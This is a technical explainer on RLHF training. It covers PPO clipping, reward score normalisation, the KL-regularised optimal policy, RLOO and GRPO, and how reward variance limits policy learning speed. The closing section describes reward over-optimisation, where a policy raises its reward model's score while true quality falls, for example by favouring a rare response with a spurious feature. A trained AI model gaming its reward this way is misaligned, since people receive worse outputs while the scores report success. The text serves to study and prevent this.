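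Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each. They scaled scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Without any clipping or penalty, the average score was −0.39, mostly because of a very low score on one task. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the best version that used a KL penalty instead averaged 0.74. That penalty limited each step's distance from the previous policy. The RLHF penalty limits the total distance from the reference model, so this result is not evidence against using it.

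### Fixing the zero point and the scale

The ranking loss depends only on the differences between scores, so their zero point is arbitrary. With a perfect critic, this wouldn't affect PPO, because adding 10 to every score would also add 10 to every value and leave the advantages unchanged. But a real critic takes time to adjust to such a shift. If the scores in the example rose by 10 while the critic still predicted 0.7, the first token's advantage would be 10.4, and PPO would raise the probability of nearly everything the policy wrote, good or bad. Initializing the critic from the reward model reduces this problem because the critic then starts with the same offset.

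Fixed penalties are another reason to set the zero point. A score of −1 for an unfinished response is a harsh penalty if finished responses average 5, but a reward if they average −3. In InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues set the average score of human demonstrations to 0, so a score of 0 means "as good as a typical human answer". Huang and colleagues did the same with human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues gave the reference model's responses a mean score of 0 and a variance of 1, so a score of 0 means "as good as the starting policy".

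Even when reward scores average zero, the fixed penalty can leave a summary that never ends with a higher score than finished ones. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a reward model scored the human summary of a Reddit post about a failing relationship −1.7 and the supervised model's summary −3.4, both below the −1 that an unending summary would have received.

Setting the variance of the reward scores to 1 changes the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward. The scores from Huang's largest reward model had a standard deviation of about 1.9 on its validation set. Dividing them by 1.9 without changing β would have almost the same effect as doubling β. InstructGPT's normalisation changed only the offset, so the difference between two scores still represented the log odds that a labeller would prefer one response to the other.

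Some programs also rescale advantages or rewards during PPO. Huang and colleagues whitened the advantages by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. An advantage of 0.4 becomes negative if the batch average is 0.5. They also tried dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, and found that this led to shorter summaries and lower preference rates. The code for that step doesn't subtract the average reward. Doing so would add or remove the same amount at every token, making a response's total reward depend on its length.

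### The policy that the objective favours

The steps so far show how PPO moves a policy. The objective also has an exact solution, which shows where the policy would end up with unlimited training. For one prompt, let ρ(y) be the reference model's probability for response y, π(y) the policy's and s(y) the score. The average reward, after the penalty, is:

J(π) = Σ π(y) [s(y) − β ln(π(y)/ρ(y))]

Now define a policy that multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the score, and divide by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1:

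π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(s(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms gives s(y) = β ln(π*(y)/ρ(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the first formula cancels ρ and leaves:

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π, π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. At this optimum, the score minus the penalty is β ln Z for every response, so moving probability from one response to another would not increase the objective.

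The earlier example had four responses with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5. Suppose the reference model generates each with probability 0.25.

| β | A (2.0) | B (1.0) | C (0.5) | D (−0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.598 | 0.220 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 0.5 | 0.839 | 0.114 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| 0.02 | almost 1 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 3 × 10⁻³³ | 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵ |

At β = 1, these are the softmax probabilities from the best-of-four loss. Doubling all the scores has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, because exp(2s/β) = exp(s/(β/2)), so doubling them at β = 1 would give the second row. Readers therefore can't infer much from a published β about how close a project kept its policy to the reference model unless they also know the scale of the scores.

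As with the ranking loss, adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing, because Z cancels it.

### From rater agreement to the policy

These formulas connect the labellers' votes to the policy's ideal behaviour. If 7 of 10 raters prefer response A to B, a reward model that fits their votes has a score gap of 0.847. Dividing the optimal probability of A by that of B gives the change in log odds between the two responses:

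shift in log odds = (s_A − s_B)/β = 0.847/β

At β = 1, a policy that started out writing A and B equally often would end up writing A 70% of the time and B 30%, matching the votes. At β = 0.02, the log-odds shift by 42.4, so the same policy would end up favoring A by about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ to 1. It would almost never write B, although B got 30% of the votes. The same would be true even if the reference model had been 1,000 times as likely to write B as A.

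The same multiplication applies to the reward model's errors. Suppose the better of two responses should score 0.05 higher, but the reward model scores the worse one 0.1 too high. The worse response then leads by 0.05, and at β = 0.02 the optimal odds favour it by e^2.5, or about 12 to 1.

In practice, training can stop far short of this. InstructGPT's policy generated only about eight responses to each prompt, so most possible pairs of responses never appeared in the same batch. The policy had to learn about each response largely from others with similar features. Clipping and a small learning rate also limit how far the policy moves per batch.

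Ziegler and colleagues measured how far PPO's rewards fall below the optimum in an experiment where a sentiment classifier supplied the reward, which let them estimate the optimum directly. To estimate it, they drew many continuations from a 124-million-parameter reference model and reweighted them by exp(score/β). After PPO had trained on two million continuations, the number used in their main experiments, its rewards were still significantly below the optimum for the same KL divergence. More training closed most of the gap. At larger divergences, estimating the optimum required more samples than they could draw, so the size of the gap there is unknown.

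### InstructGPT's settings and result

Ouyang and colleagues published unusually full settings, which the table compares with those of Huang's summarisation models.

| Setting | InstructGPT | Huang's summarisation models |
|---|---|---|
| Responses sampled (episodes) | 256,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Responses per batch | 512 | 512 |
| Passes over each batch | 1, in 8 minibatches of 64 | 4, each on the whole batch |
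| β | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Clip range ε | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Discount γ | 1 | 1 |
| Sampling temperature | 1 | 0.7 |
| Critic's starting point | the reward model | the reward model |

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage consisted of 500 batches, each split into eight minibatches, for a total of 4,000 gradient steps. The probability ratios were exactly 1 in the first minibatch of each batch, so clipping could matter only in the other seven. Policies of all three sizes used the same reward model and a critic of the same size, which made it easier to compare the effects of policy size.

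PPO alone made the models worse at some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these declines by adding gradients from next-token training on GPT-3's pretraining data. They used eight pretraining examples for every sampled response and multiplied the pretraining gradients by 27.8. The closed-form optimum above does not account for these added gradients.

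In the main evaluation, labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time. When GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behaviour, the figure was 71 ± 4%. Both figures include the benefit of supervised fine-tuning, so InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate against the supervised baseline is a better guide to what the reward model and PPO added. The results established RLHF as a practical method in 2022, but they don't show whether PPO was the best algorithm for it, since the project didn't compare PPO with another reinforcement learning method.

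### What RLOO and GRPO change

Two algorithms do without PPO's critic by comparing several responses to the same prompt.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) treats the whole response as a single action. Each response's baseline is the average reward of the other responses sampled for the same prompt. The update raises or lowers the log probability of the full response in proportion to its reward minus this baseline. Because a response's own reward doesn't enter its baseline, the baseline reduces noise in the update without biasing it.

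GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group, including the response itself, and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four responses have rewards of 1.1, 0.7, 0.5 and −0.3:

| Reward | RLOO baseline | RLOO advantage | Reward minus group mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.18 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
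| −0.3 | 0.77 | −1.07 | −0.80 | −1.57 |

Before GRPO's division, the two methods differ only by a constant factor (4/3 for groups of four). The division has a larger effect because it makes the update depend on how much the rewards in each group vary. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists normalising over the wrong set of responses as a common programming error, since doing so removes the comparison within each prompt.

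GRPO keeps PPO's probability ratios and clipping, so *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes it as PPO with a different advantage function. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it can't distinguish a poor opening from a good recovery, whereas PPO's critic might. It also moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss and averages over the tokens in each response, as the formula in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows. A token in a 400-token response therefore has a quarter of the weight of a token in a 100-token response.

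*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that a small group gives a noisy baseline. For RLOO with k independent responses per prompt, the variance of the advantage is 1 + 1/(k − 1) times what an exact baseline for the prompt would give. This factor is 2 with two responses, 1.33 with four and 1.07 with 16. A larger group gives a less noisy baseline, but a batch of 512 responses in groups of 16 covers only 32 prompts.

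### Whether language models need the rest of PPO

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) argues that PPO solves problems that RLHF mostly doesn't have. A robot policy starts out random, so its updates are noisy and can ruin the policy, whereas a fine-tuned language model already writes sensible text and concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step. The reward model also scores only complete responses, so estimating the value of partial ones may add complexity for little benefit.

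"Back to Basics" tested whether PPO's components are needed for RLHF by removing them one at a time. Among λ values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, higher values always gave higher reward. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average, and turning it off did no harm. Removing the probability ratio as well made no meaningful difference. These tests are persuasive because each changes little else, but they measure the reward model's score, not quality as people judge it.

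Ahmadian and colleagues then compared complete algorithms by their win rates against the original responses in each dataset, with GPT-4 judging in place of humans.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
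| Learned baseline, λ = 1, no clipping or ratio | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

The 32-point gap between RLOO and PPO in the last column probably overstates the difference between the algorithms. PPO's dialogue responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four responses, which suggests that this PPO run had a problem that better tuning might have fixed. RLOO also used more responses per prompt. REINFORCE didn't have that advantage and still beat PPO on all three tasks, as well as by a wide margin in NVIDIA's test on Arena Hard.

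Clipping rarely took effect in these experiments because the policy changed slowly between batches. It may matter more in a program that takes many steps on each batch, or trains on responses from an older policy, because the ratios would be further from 1.

Work on long reasoning tasks has partly defended the critic. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that PPO becomes unstable on long sequences because its value estimates are inaccurate, and *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) also attributes the failure to how the value model learns. The weights in generalised advantage estimation help explain this. At λ = 0.95, the final δ of a 500-token response has a weight of about 10⁻¹¹ at the first token, so the updates for early tokens depend almost entirely on the critic.

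An alternative to dropping the critic is to train it better. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a later variant of PPO that trains the critic in advance and adjusts λ to the length of the response. According to the survey, this makes advantages finer-grained and more stable on long reasoning problems. As in Wei and colleagues' comparison, the evidence comes mainly from tasks with checkable answers, so it doesn't overturn Ahmadian and colleagues' results on short responses scored by a learned reward model.

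## How the spread of reward scores sets the speed of policy learning

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a policy slowly, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the size of a policy update depends on the distances between them. The relevant measure of spread is the reward variance, the variance of the scores over responses that the policy writes to one prompt. This differs from the spread of ratings in the labels, which can affect how fast the reward model learns.

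### The policy gradient as a covariance

Without the KL penalty, the objective for one prompt is just the average score, where π(y) is the policy's probability of response y and s(y) is its score:

J = Σ π(y) s(y)

The slope of a probability is the probability times the slope of its logarithm, so the gradient of J for the policy's weights is:

∇J = Σ π(y) s(y) ∇ln π(y)

The probabilities always add up to 1, so ∇ln π(y) averages zero over the policy's responses. Subtracting the average score s̄ from every score therefore leaves the gradient unchanged:

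∇J = Σ π(y) [s(y) − s̄] ∇ln π(y)

The gradient of the expected score is the covariance of the score with the gradient of the log probability. If all the responses to a prompt have the same score, this covariance is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, even if all the responses are terrible.

Suppose the policy writes only two responses, A and B, each with probability 0.5, and training adjusts the logit gap, which is the log odds of A over B. A small increase in the gap raises ln π(A) by half that increase and lowers ln π(B) by the same amount. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, subtracting the mean score of 0.5 gives a gradient of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25. With scores of 0.55 and 0.45, the ranking is the same but the gradient is 0.025, ten times smaller. The gradient falls in proportion to the standard deviation of the rewards, which also drops tenfold, while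 the variance drops a hundredfold, from 0.25 to 0.0025.

If the steps are very small, the policy takes ten times as long to raise A's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 under the narrower scores, but it may still end up giving A a much higher probability than the alternative. With a KL coefficient of 0.02, a score gap of 0.1 makes A's odds under the optimal policy e⁵, or about 148, times its odds under the reference policy.

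Reward variance also depends on the policy. If A scores 1 and B scores 0 but the policy generates A only 1% of the time, the variance and the gradient are both 0.0099. Raising A's probability to 90% then takes about nine times as long as it does from 50%.

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) uses the covariance between rewards and log-probability gradients to compare algorithms. An algorithm can estimate this covariance by centring either quantity. RLOO and Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, centre the rewards. Another method centres the log-probability gradients. Adding a constant to all the rewards is normally harmless because its effects cancel out. Clipping the probability ratios can break this cancellation, and the paper shows that the covariance form restores it.

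### Why small gaps are vulnerable to noise

Dividing every score on every prompt by ten would do little harm by itself, because Adam's steps barely depend on the overall size of the gradients and a developer could reduce the KL coefficient to match. Problems arise when scores bunch together on some prompts but not others, or when other errors stay the same size as the scores shrink.

The critic is one source of such errors. Suppose it predicts an average score of 0.6 for the two-response prompt, when the true average is 0.5. The table shows what each sampled response contributes to the gradient of the logit gap.

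| Scores of A and B | When the policy samples A | When it samples B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.250 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | −0.025 | 0.075 | 0.025 |

The critic's error doesn't change the average in either row. But in the second row, sampling A makes A less likely, even though A is the better response. It takes many samples for the policy's updates to average out in the correct direction.

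### Prompts on which PPO stalls

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved an upper limit on the gradient for one prompt, with rewards between −1 and 1:

gradient norm ≤ 6 × L × G × (reward standard deviation)^(2/3)

L is the length of the response, and G is the greatest sensitivity of the network's token scores to its weights. The covariance formula also gives a limit proportional to the standard deviation itself, because a covariance can't exceed the product of two standard deviations. The result extends to PPO. When PPO starts on a new batch, the policy is identical to the one that wrote the responses, so the same limit applies. The limit loosens in later steps on that batch as the policy changes.

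They then trained GPT-2 and T5-base, two small language models, with PPO and Adam on seven text-generation datasets. Three of the datasets had many prompts on which the model's responses before training all scored about equally badly. In one of these, NarrativeQA, the model was asked questions about passages of text but often continued the passage instead of answering, so hardly any sample earned a better reward than the rest. Across its prompts, the initial standard deviation of the reward correlated at 0.48 with the change in reward from PPO, but at only 0.05 with the change from supervised fine-tuning.

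The average training reward on NarrativeQA was 0.10 after PPO alone and 0.54 when supervised fine-tuning came first. Raising the learning rate by a factor of ten to 1,000 didn't help, and neither did a higher sampling temperature or a bonus for varied output. Adam didn't solve the problem either, because it doesn't change each prompt's share of the batch's gradient. A supervised stage with 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the usual steps was enough for PPO to reach 96% of the reward that it reached after the full supervised stage.

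Razin, Zhou and colleagues tested whether these results arose only because the policy never sampled a good answer. They trained classifiers with so few possible outputs that they could calculate the exact gradient. Reward maximisation still made very slow progress on the inputs with little reward variance, while supervised training learned them quickly. The language-model experiments didn't use rewards learned from human feedback, so they don't show how often a real reward model causes the problem.

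### A minimum training time

A small gradient at the start wouldn't matter much if it grew quickly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that it can't, because low reward variance also makes the higher derivatives of the objective small. The time t needed to raise the average reward by a chosen amount satisfies:

t ≥ C × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

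The average is over the training prompts, with responses from the initial policy. C depends on the chosen gain, the KL coefficient, the maximum response length and the network's sensitivity to its weights. If C stays the same, cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold. The result applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score.

The theorem covers any policy that produces its tokens with softmax, as language models do. It assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples. The denominator of C includes the squared response length, which is 262,144 for 512 tokens, so the formula is useful for seeing how time scales with variance but not for predicting training time. Because the formula gives only a minimum time, low variance guarantees slow learning, but learning can still be slow when variance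 is high.

Two further theorems cover tabular policies, which have a separate adjustable number for every possible response. For these policies, the proof uses a stronger exponent of −1/2. This matches the two-response example, where a hundredfold fall in variance made training take ten times as long.

One of these theorems shows that a policy can learn arbitrarily more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model than from one that gets almost every pair wrong. The accurate model puts all the likely responses in the right order but gives them nearly equal scores. The inaccurate model gives one good response a much higher score than everything else and puts the rest in the wrong order. For a while, the policy improves faster with the inaccurate model because it moves towards that good response.

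The other theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose a reward model gives one good response a score of 1 and all others −1. If the policy writes that response 30% of the time, the reward variance is 0.84. If another policy writes it once in 10,000 responses, the variance is 0.0004. This second policy might learn faster from a reward model that favours a different good response.

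Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, not their spread, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. This may help explain why RewardBench 2 scores track best-of-N results more closely than PPO results.

### A perfect ranking that teaches slowly

To test the theory, Razin, Wang and colleagues used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the true reward in place of human judgment. They relabelled UltraFeedback's response pairs with ArmoRM's preferences and trained five reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss. The models differed in the share of prompts whose training pairs came from the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia language model after supervised fine-tuning, rather than from UltraFeedback.

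The team made a sixth reward model by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts. This kept every ranking correct but removed nearly all the variance on those prompts.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
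| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, shrunken scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers first scaled each model's scores to an overall variance of 1 across 5,000 responses to 500 prompts, so a reward variance of 0.630 means that about 63% of the variance in a model's scores lies between responses to the same prompt. The rest lies between prompts and can't help the policy learn.

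The policies were then trained with RLOO, using two responses per prompt. The perfectly accurate model with shrunken scores raised the true reward significantly more slowly than the less accurate models did. Early in training, a learned reward model could raise the true reward faster than ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could fall, which is over-optimisation. Policies trained with accurate models reached a given true reward with a smaller KL divergence from the initial policy.

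The table below gives correlations between properties of the reward models and the gains after the first epoch. The combined measure averages reward variance with accuracy on both kinds of response.

| Policy and set-up | Variance and gain in the model's own score | Variance and gain in true reward | Combined measure and gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.982 | 0.834 | 0.940 |
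| Pythia-1B | 0.941 | 0.409 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on the reward model's data | 0.662 | 0.259 | 0.286 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.887 | 0.391 | 0.732 |

Variance predicted the true gain well only for the larger policy. That correlation of 0.834 comes from just six reward models, so its standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. The combined measure did better than variance in all four set-ups, although only slightly in the third, where the reward models' variances were too similar to explain much.

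The high correlations in the first column come partly from how the team measured gains. If a policy goes from writing A half the time to writing it 90% of the time, its average score rises by 0.4 times the gap between the scores of A and B. A reward model with a wider gap therefore shows a larger gain for the same change in behaviour. The true reward uses one scale for every policy, so it is the better test of learning speed.

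### High variance without accuracy

Razin, Wang and colleagues also trained several policies with four public reward models. These are the results for Pythia-2.8B with RLOO:

| Reward model | RewardBench | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Gain in own score | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.518 | 73.5% | 0.288 | 0.167 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.419 | 72.0% | 0.331 | 0.140 |
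| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.527 | 74.1% | 0.384 | 0.131 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.540 | 64.3% | 0.583 | 0.094 |

RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance of the four reward models. Training the policy on it produced the largest gain in its own score but the smallest gain in true reward. Its scores were well separated but too often in the wrong order. Someone choosing a reward model by variance alone would have picked the worst of the four for this policy.

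The RewardBench order happens to match the order of true gains here, but it didn't for a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy. That policy gained 0.320 from RM-Tulu-V2-8B and 0.278 from GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which ranks higher on RewardBench. A team would do better to measure both variance and accuracy on samples from the policy it plans to train.

The team repeated part of this comparison with GRPO but ran no experiments with PPO, citing the compute it requires. The 2023 theorem gives reason to expect a similar effect in PPO, though PPO's critic and advantage normalisation could make the effect larger or smaller.

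### Normalising over a batch or a group

Normalising advantages over a batch, as most PPO implementations do, keeps the scale of updates similar across reward models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that this normalisation also changes the direction of the exact gradient, and that a small minibatch gives noisy estimates of the mean and standard deviation. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that rescaling the rewards beforehand made little difference to PPO training.

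GRPO instead divides by the standard deviation of the reward scores for one prompt's responses. To compare the two methods, suppose a batch contains two prompts, each with two responses.

| Quantity | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1 and 0 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
| After subtracting the prompt's average | ±0.5 | ±0.05 |
| After dividing by the batch's standard deviation | ±1.41 | ±0.14 |
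| After dividing by the group's standard deviation | ±1 | ±1 |

Batch normalisation corrects the overall scale but leaves the first prompt with ten times the influence of the second. Group normalisation removes this imbalance, so learning no longer stalls on a prompt with closely spaced scores.

Group normalisation also discards information about how much better one response is than another. With Bradley-Terry scores, a gap of 1 means that about 73% of labellers are expected to prefer the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 0.1 means 52.5%. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that, with two responses, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference. GRPO therefore gives both gaps the same weight, even if the smaller one is just an error in the reward model.

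When all the rewards in a group are identical, their standard deviation is zero, and standard GRPO programs set the advantages to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) describes. Such ties often happen with right-or-wrong rewards, but a reward model's scores almost never tie exactly. A group with nearly identical scores can therefore get a full-sized update, even though an exact tie would get none.

For example, *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) reports that two widely used image reward models give very similar scores to different images for the same prompt. Dividing by such a small standard deviation magnifies meaningless differences, and training on them raises the scores while the images get worse. Language reward models may separate responses better, but dividing by a small standard deviation would magnify differences in their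 scores too.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a milder effect with right-or-wrong rewards. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), if the policy succeeds with probability p, the gradient with respect to its log odds of success is p(1 − p) under Dr. GRPO and, with large groups, √(p(1 − p)) under GRPO. The gradient for a prompt with 99% success is therefore about 1/25 as large as for one with 50% success under Dr. GRPO, and about 1/5 as large under GRPO. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) also finds that GRPO's maximum gradient still grows with the standard deviation. With right-or-wrong rewards, the variance is low because one outcome is rare, and the division doesn't change how often the policy produces that outcome.

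Dividing by the group's standard deviation can greatly increase the advantage of a lone success. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that it multiplies advantages by nearly 3 when one response in a group of eight succeeds, and by around 10 when one succeeds in a group of 64 to 128. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that small standard deviations can make gradients unstable, and recommends Dr. GRPO as the remedy.

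A compromise is to subtract the group's average reward but divide by the batch's standard deviation. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes this method in a variant of REINFORCE++. According to *REINFORCE++* (2025), the average and standard deviation hardly vary between batches of about 1,000 responses, so this division is almost the same as dividing by a constant. The method removes differences in average reward between prompts without magnifying small reward gaps within a group, but prompts whose rewards vary little still get small updates.

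### Choosing prompts and changing rewards

A team can also skip low-variance prompts instead of amplifying them. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) describes one method that discards a prompt if all its responses receive the same reward, and another, GRESO, that uses past rewards to skip such prompts before generating any responses. *MMR1* (2025), a project on reasoning about images and text, favours prompts with varied outcomes. It supports this with a theorem that, for plain REINFORCE, the guaranteed improvement is proportional to the reward variance.

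Most of this work uses checkable answers, but *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on conversational models in commercial use, applies the idea to learned reward models. The developers first selected the prompts with the lowest average scores, to find difficult ones. But long conversations scored low whatever their difficulty, so this method selected four times too many roleplay and romantic prompts. The developers then switched to prompts whose responses had the highest score variance. Variance doesn't depend on the arbitrary level of each prompt's scores, although selecting for it could also favour prompts on which the reward model is erratic.

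Choosing prompts whose rewards vary more doesn't help every model. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested a rule that picks, from 24 prompts, the eight whose predicted chance of success is closest to one half, where a right-or-wrong reward varies most. The rule helped two of six models. Both gains appeared again with new random seeds, and choosing eight of the 24 at random gave no benefit, so the gains came from how the rule selected prompts.

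Guo and colleagues compared two ways of choosing prompts for DPO, by preference variance and by largest reward gap. Choosing by preference variance worked better with reward models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and its advantage was largest with the 1-billion-parameter model, which was the least reliable.

*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) adjusts the rewards to increase their variance under the initial policy, and cites the minimum-time theorem as proof that this speeds up training. But the theorem gives only a minimum training time, and lowering that minimum doesn't guarantee faster training.

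*ReDit* (2025), which also cites the theorem, adds random noise to the rewards and reports steadier gradients on mathematics problems. Noise that is independent of the response has zero covariance with the log-probability gradient, so before any normalisation it adds variance to the update without changing its average. Any benefit must therefore have another source, perhaps GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation, which the noise keeps from getting very small.

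Multiplying all the rewards by a constant above 1 raises their variance, but Razin, Wang and colleagues found in preliminary tests that it didn't change their results. They warn that it amplifies noise along with the signal. They suggest training reward models with larger margins instead, but didn't test this. *Llama 2* reported that margins made scores more extreme. This might raise reward variance, but not necessarily on the policy's own responses.

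### From the labels to the policy

A wider spread of ratings in the labels could speed up policy learning if it widened the gaps between the reward model's scores. When the labels are hard rankings, those gaps depend on how consistently people prefer one kind of response to another.

| Raters preferring A | Score gap | Reward variance | Gradient of the policy's logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
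| 7 of 10 | 0.847 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 9 of 10 | 2.197 | 1.21 | 0.55 |

Raters will often agree more about how to order responses with very different ratings, so the size of the rating difference can indirectly affect the reward scores even when training uses only the order. But if all raters agree that one response is slightly better, the score gap can be as wide as if they agreed it was much better.

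When a reward model is trained on soft targets, the spread of the ratings affects the spread of its scores. With a temperature of 2, a model that fits ratings of 7, 5, 3 and 1 has score gaps twice as wide as one that fits 5, 4, 3 and 2. If the policy writes the four responses equally often, the norm of its gradient with respect to their logits is 0.559 for the first set and 0.280 for the second. Normalising by the batch's standard deviation removes this difference if every prompt's scores widen by the same factor. Normalising by each group's standard deviation removes it even if only one prompt's scores widen, because both sets of scores then give advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

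The labelled responses may also differ from the ones the policy writes. A dataset that mixes excellent answers with useless ones has widely spread ratings, but a reward model could learn to tell the two apart and still give similar scores to everything a competent policy writes.

The closest measurement in Razin, Wang and colleagues varies the source of the labelled responses. Raising the share of prompts whose response pairs came from the policy from 0% to 100% doubled the reward variance for Pythia-2.8B, from 0.314 to 0.630. The same change barely raised the variance, from 0.746 to 0.755, for a Pythia-1B policy fine-tuned on the reward model's own data. That policy's responses already resembled those in the dataset.

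These experiments didn't vary the rating spread, and every reward model was trained on binary preferences. Because a single policy's responses are often alike, the pairs that produced the higher reward variance may have had the narrower spread in quality. A direct test would train some reward models on labels with a wide rating spread and others on the same number of labels with a narrow spread, then compare their reward variance and accuracy on the same policy's responses before running PPO with each.

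## When the policy moves beyond the reward model's data

PPO makes high-scoring responses more likely, whether they score well because they are good or because the reward model scores them too highly. The reward model was trained on responses from earlier models, so its scores become less reliable as the policy changes and its responses look less like that data. If the score keeps rising while human ratings of quality stall or fall, the policy is over-optimising the reward model.

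### How training selects errors

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the problem using three possible responses to one prompt. The reference model writes two of them with probability 0.49 each, and their true quality is 0.9 and 0.6. It writes the third, whose true quality is 0.4, with probability 0.02. The reward is 60% quality and 40% a spurious feature. If the feature is 1 for the rare response and 0 for the others, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst response scores highest.

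Given two different responses sampled from the reference model, this reward model scores the better one higher 92% of the time, because the rare response seldom appears. The table shows the optimal policy at different strengths of the KL penalty.

| KL coefficient β | Share of the rare response | KL divergence | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2% | 0 | 0.454 | 0.743 |
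| 0.1 | 9% | 0.32 | 0.525 | 0.818 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.81 | 0.559 | 0.780 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 3.05 | 0.626 | 0.471 |

Quality rises at first because the policy moves from the 0.6 response to the 0.9 response. Quality then falls as the policy produces the rare response more and more often, while the reward keeps rising.

Random errors in the scores wouldn't necessarily cause such a fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) analyzes the case where the score is the true reward plus independent noise. If the true reward and the noise are normally distributed, with variances of 3 and 1, a response that scores 4 points above average has an expected true reward 3 points above average. The policy improves less than its score suggests, but a higher score still means a better response on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses outside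 the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

More labels of the same kind wouldn't solve this. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a reward model generally can't reproduce human judgments exactly, so training finds the closest fit for the responses in the data. Suppose people like longer answers up to 300 words and then start to dislike them, but the reward model can only learn a straight line. If every labelled answer has fewer than 200 words, the line slopes upwards no matter how many labels are collected. For a policy that writes 500-word answers, the best line would slope downwards.

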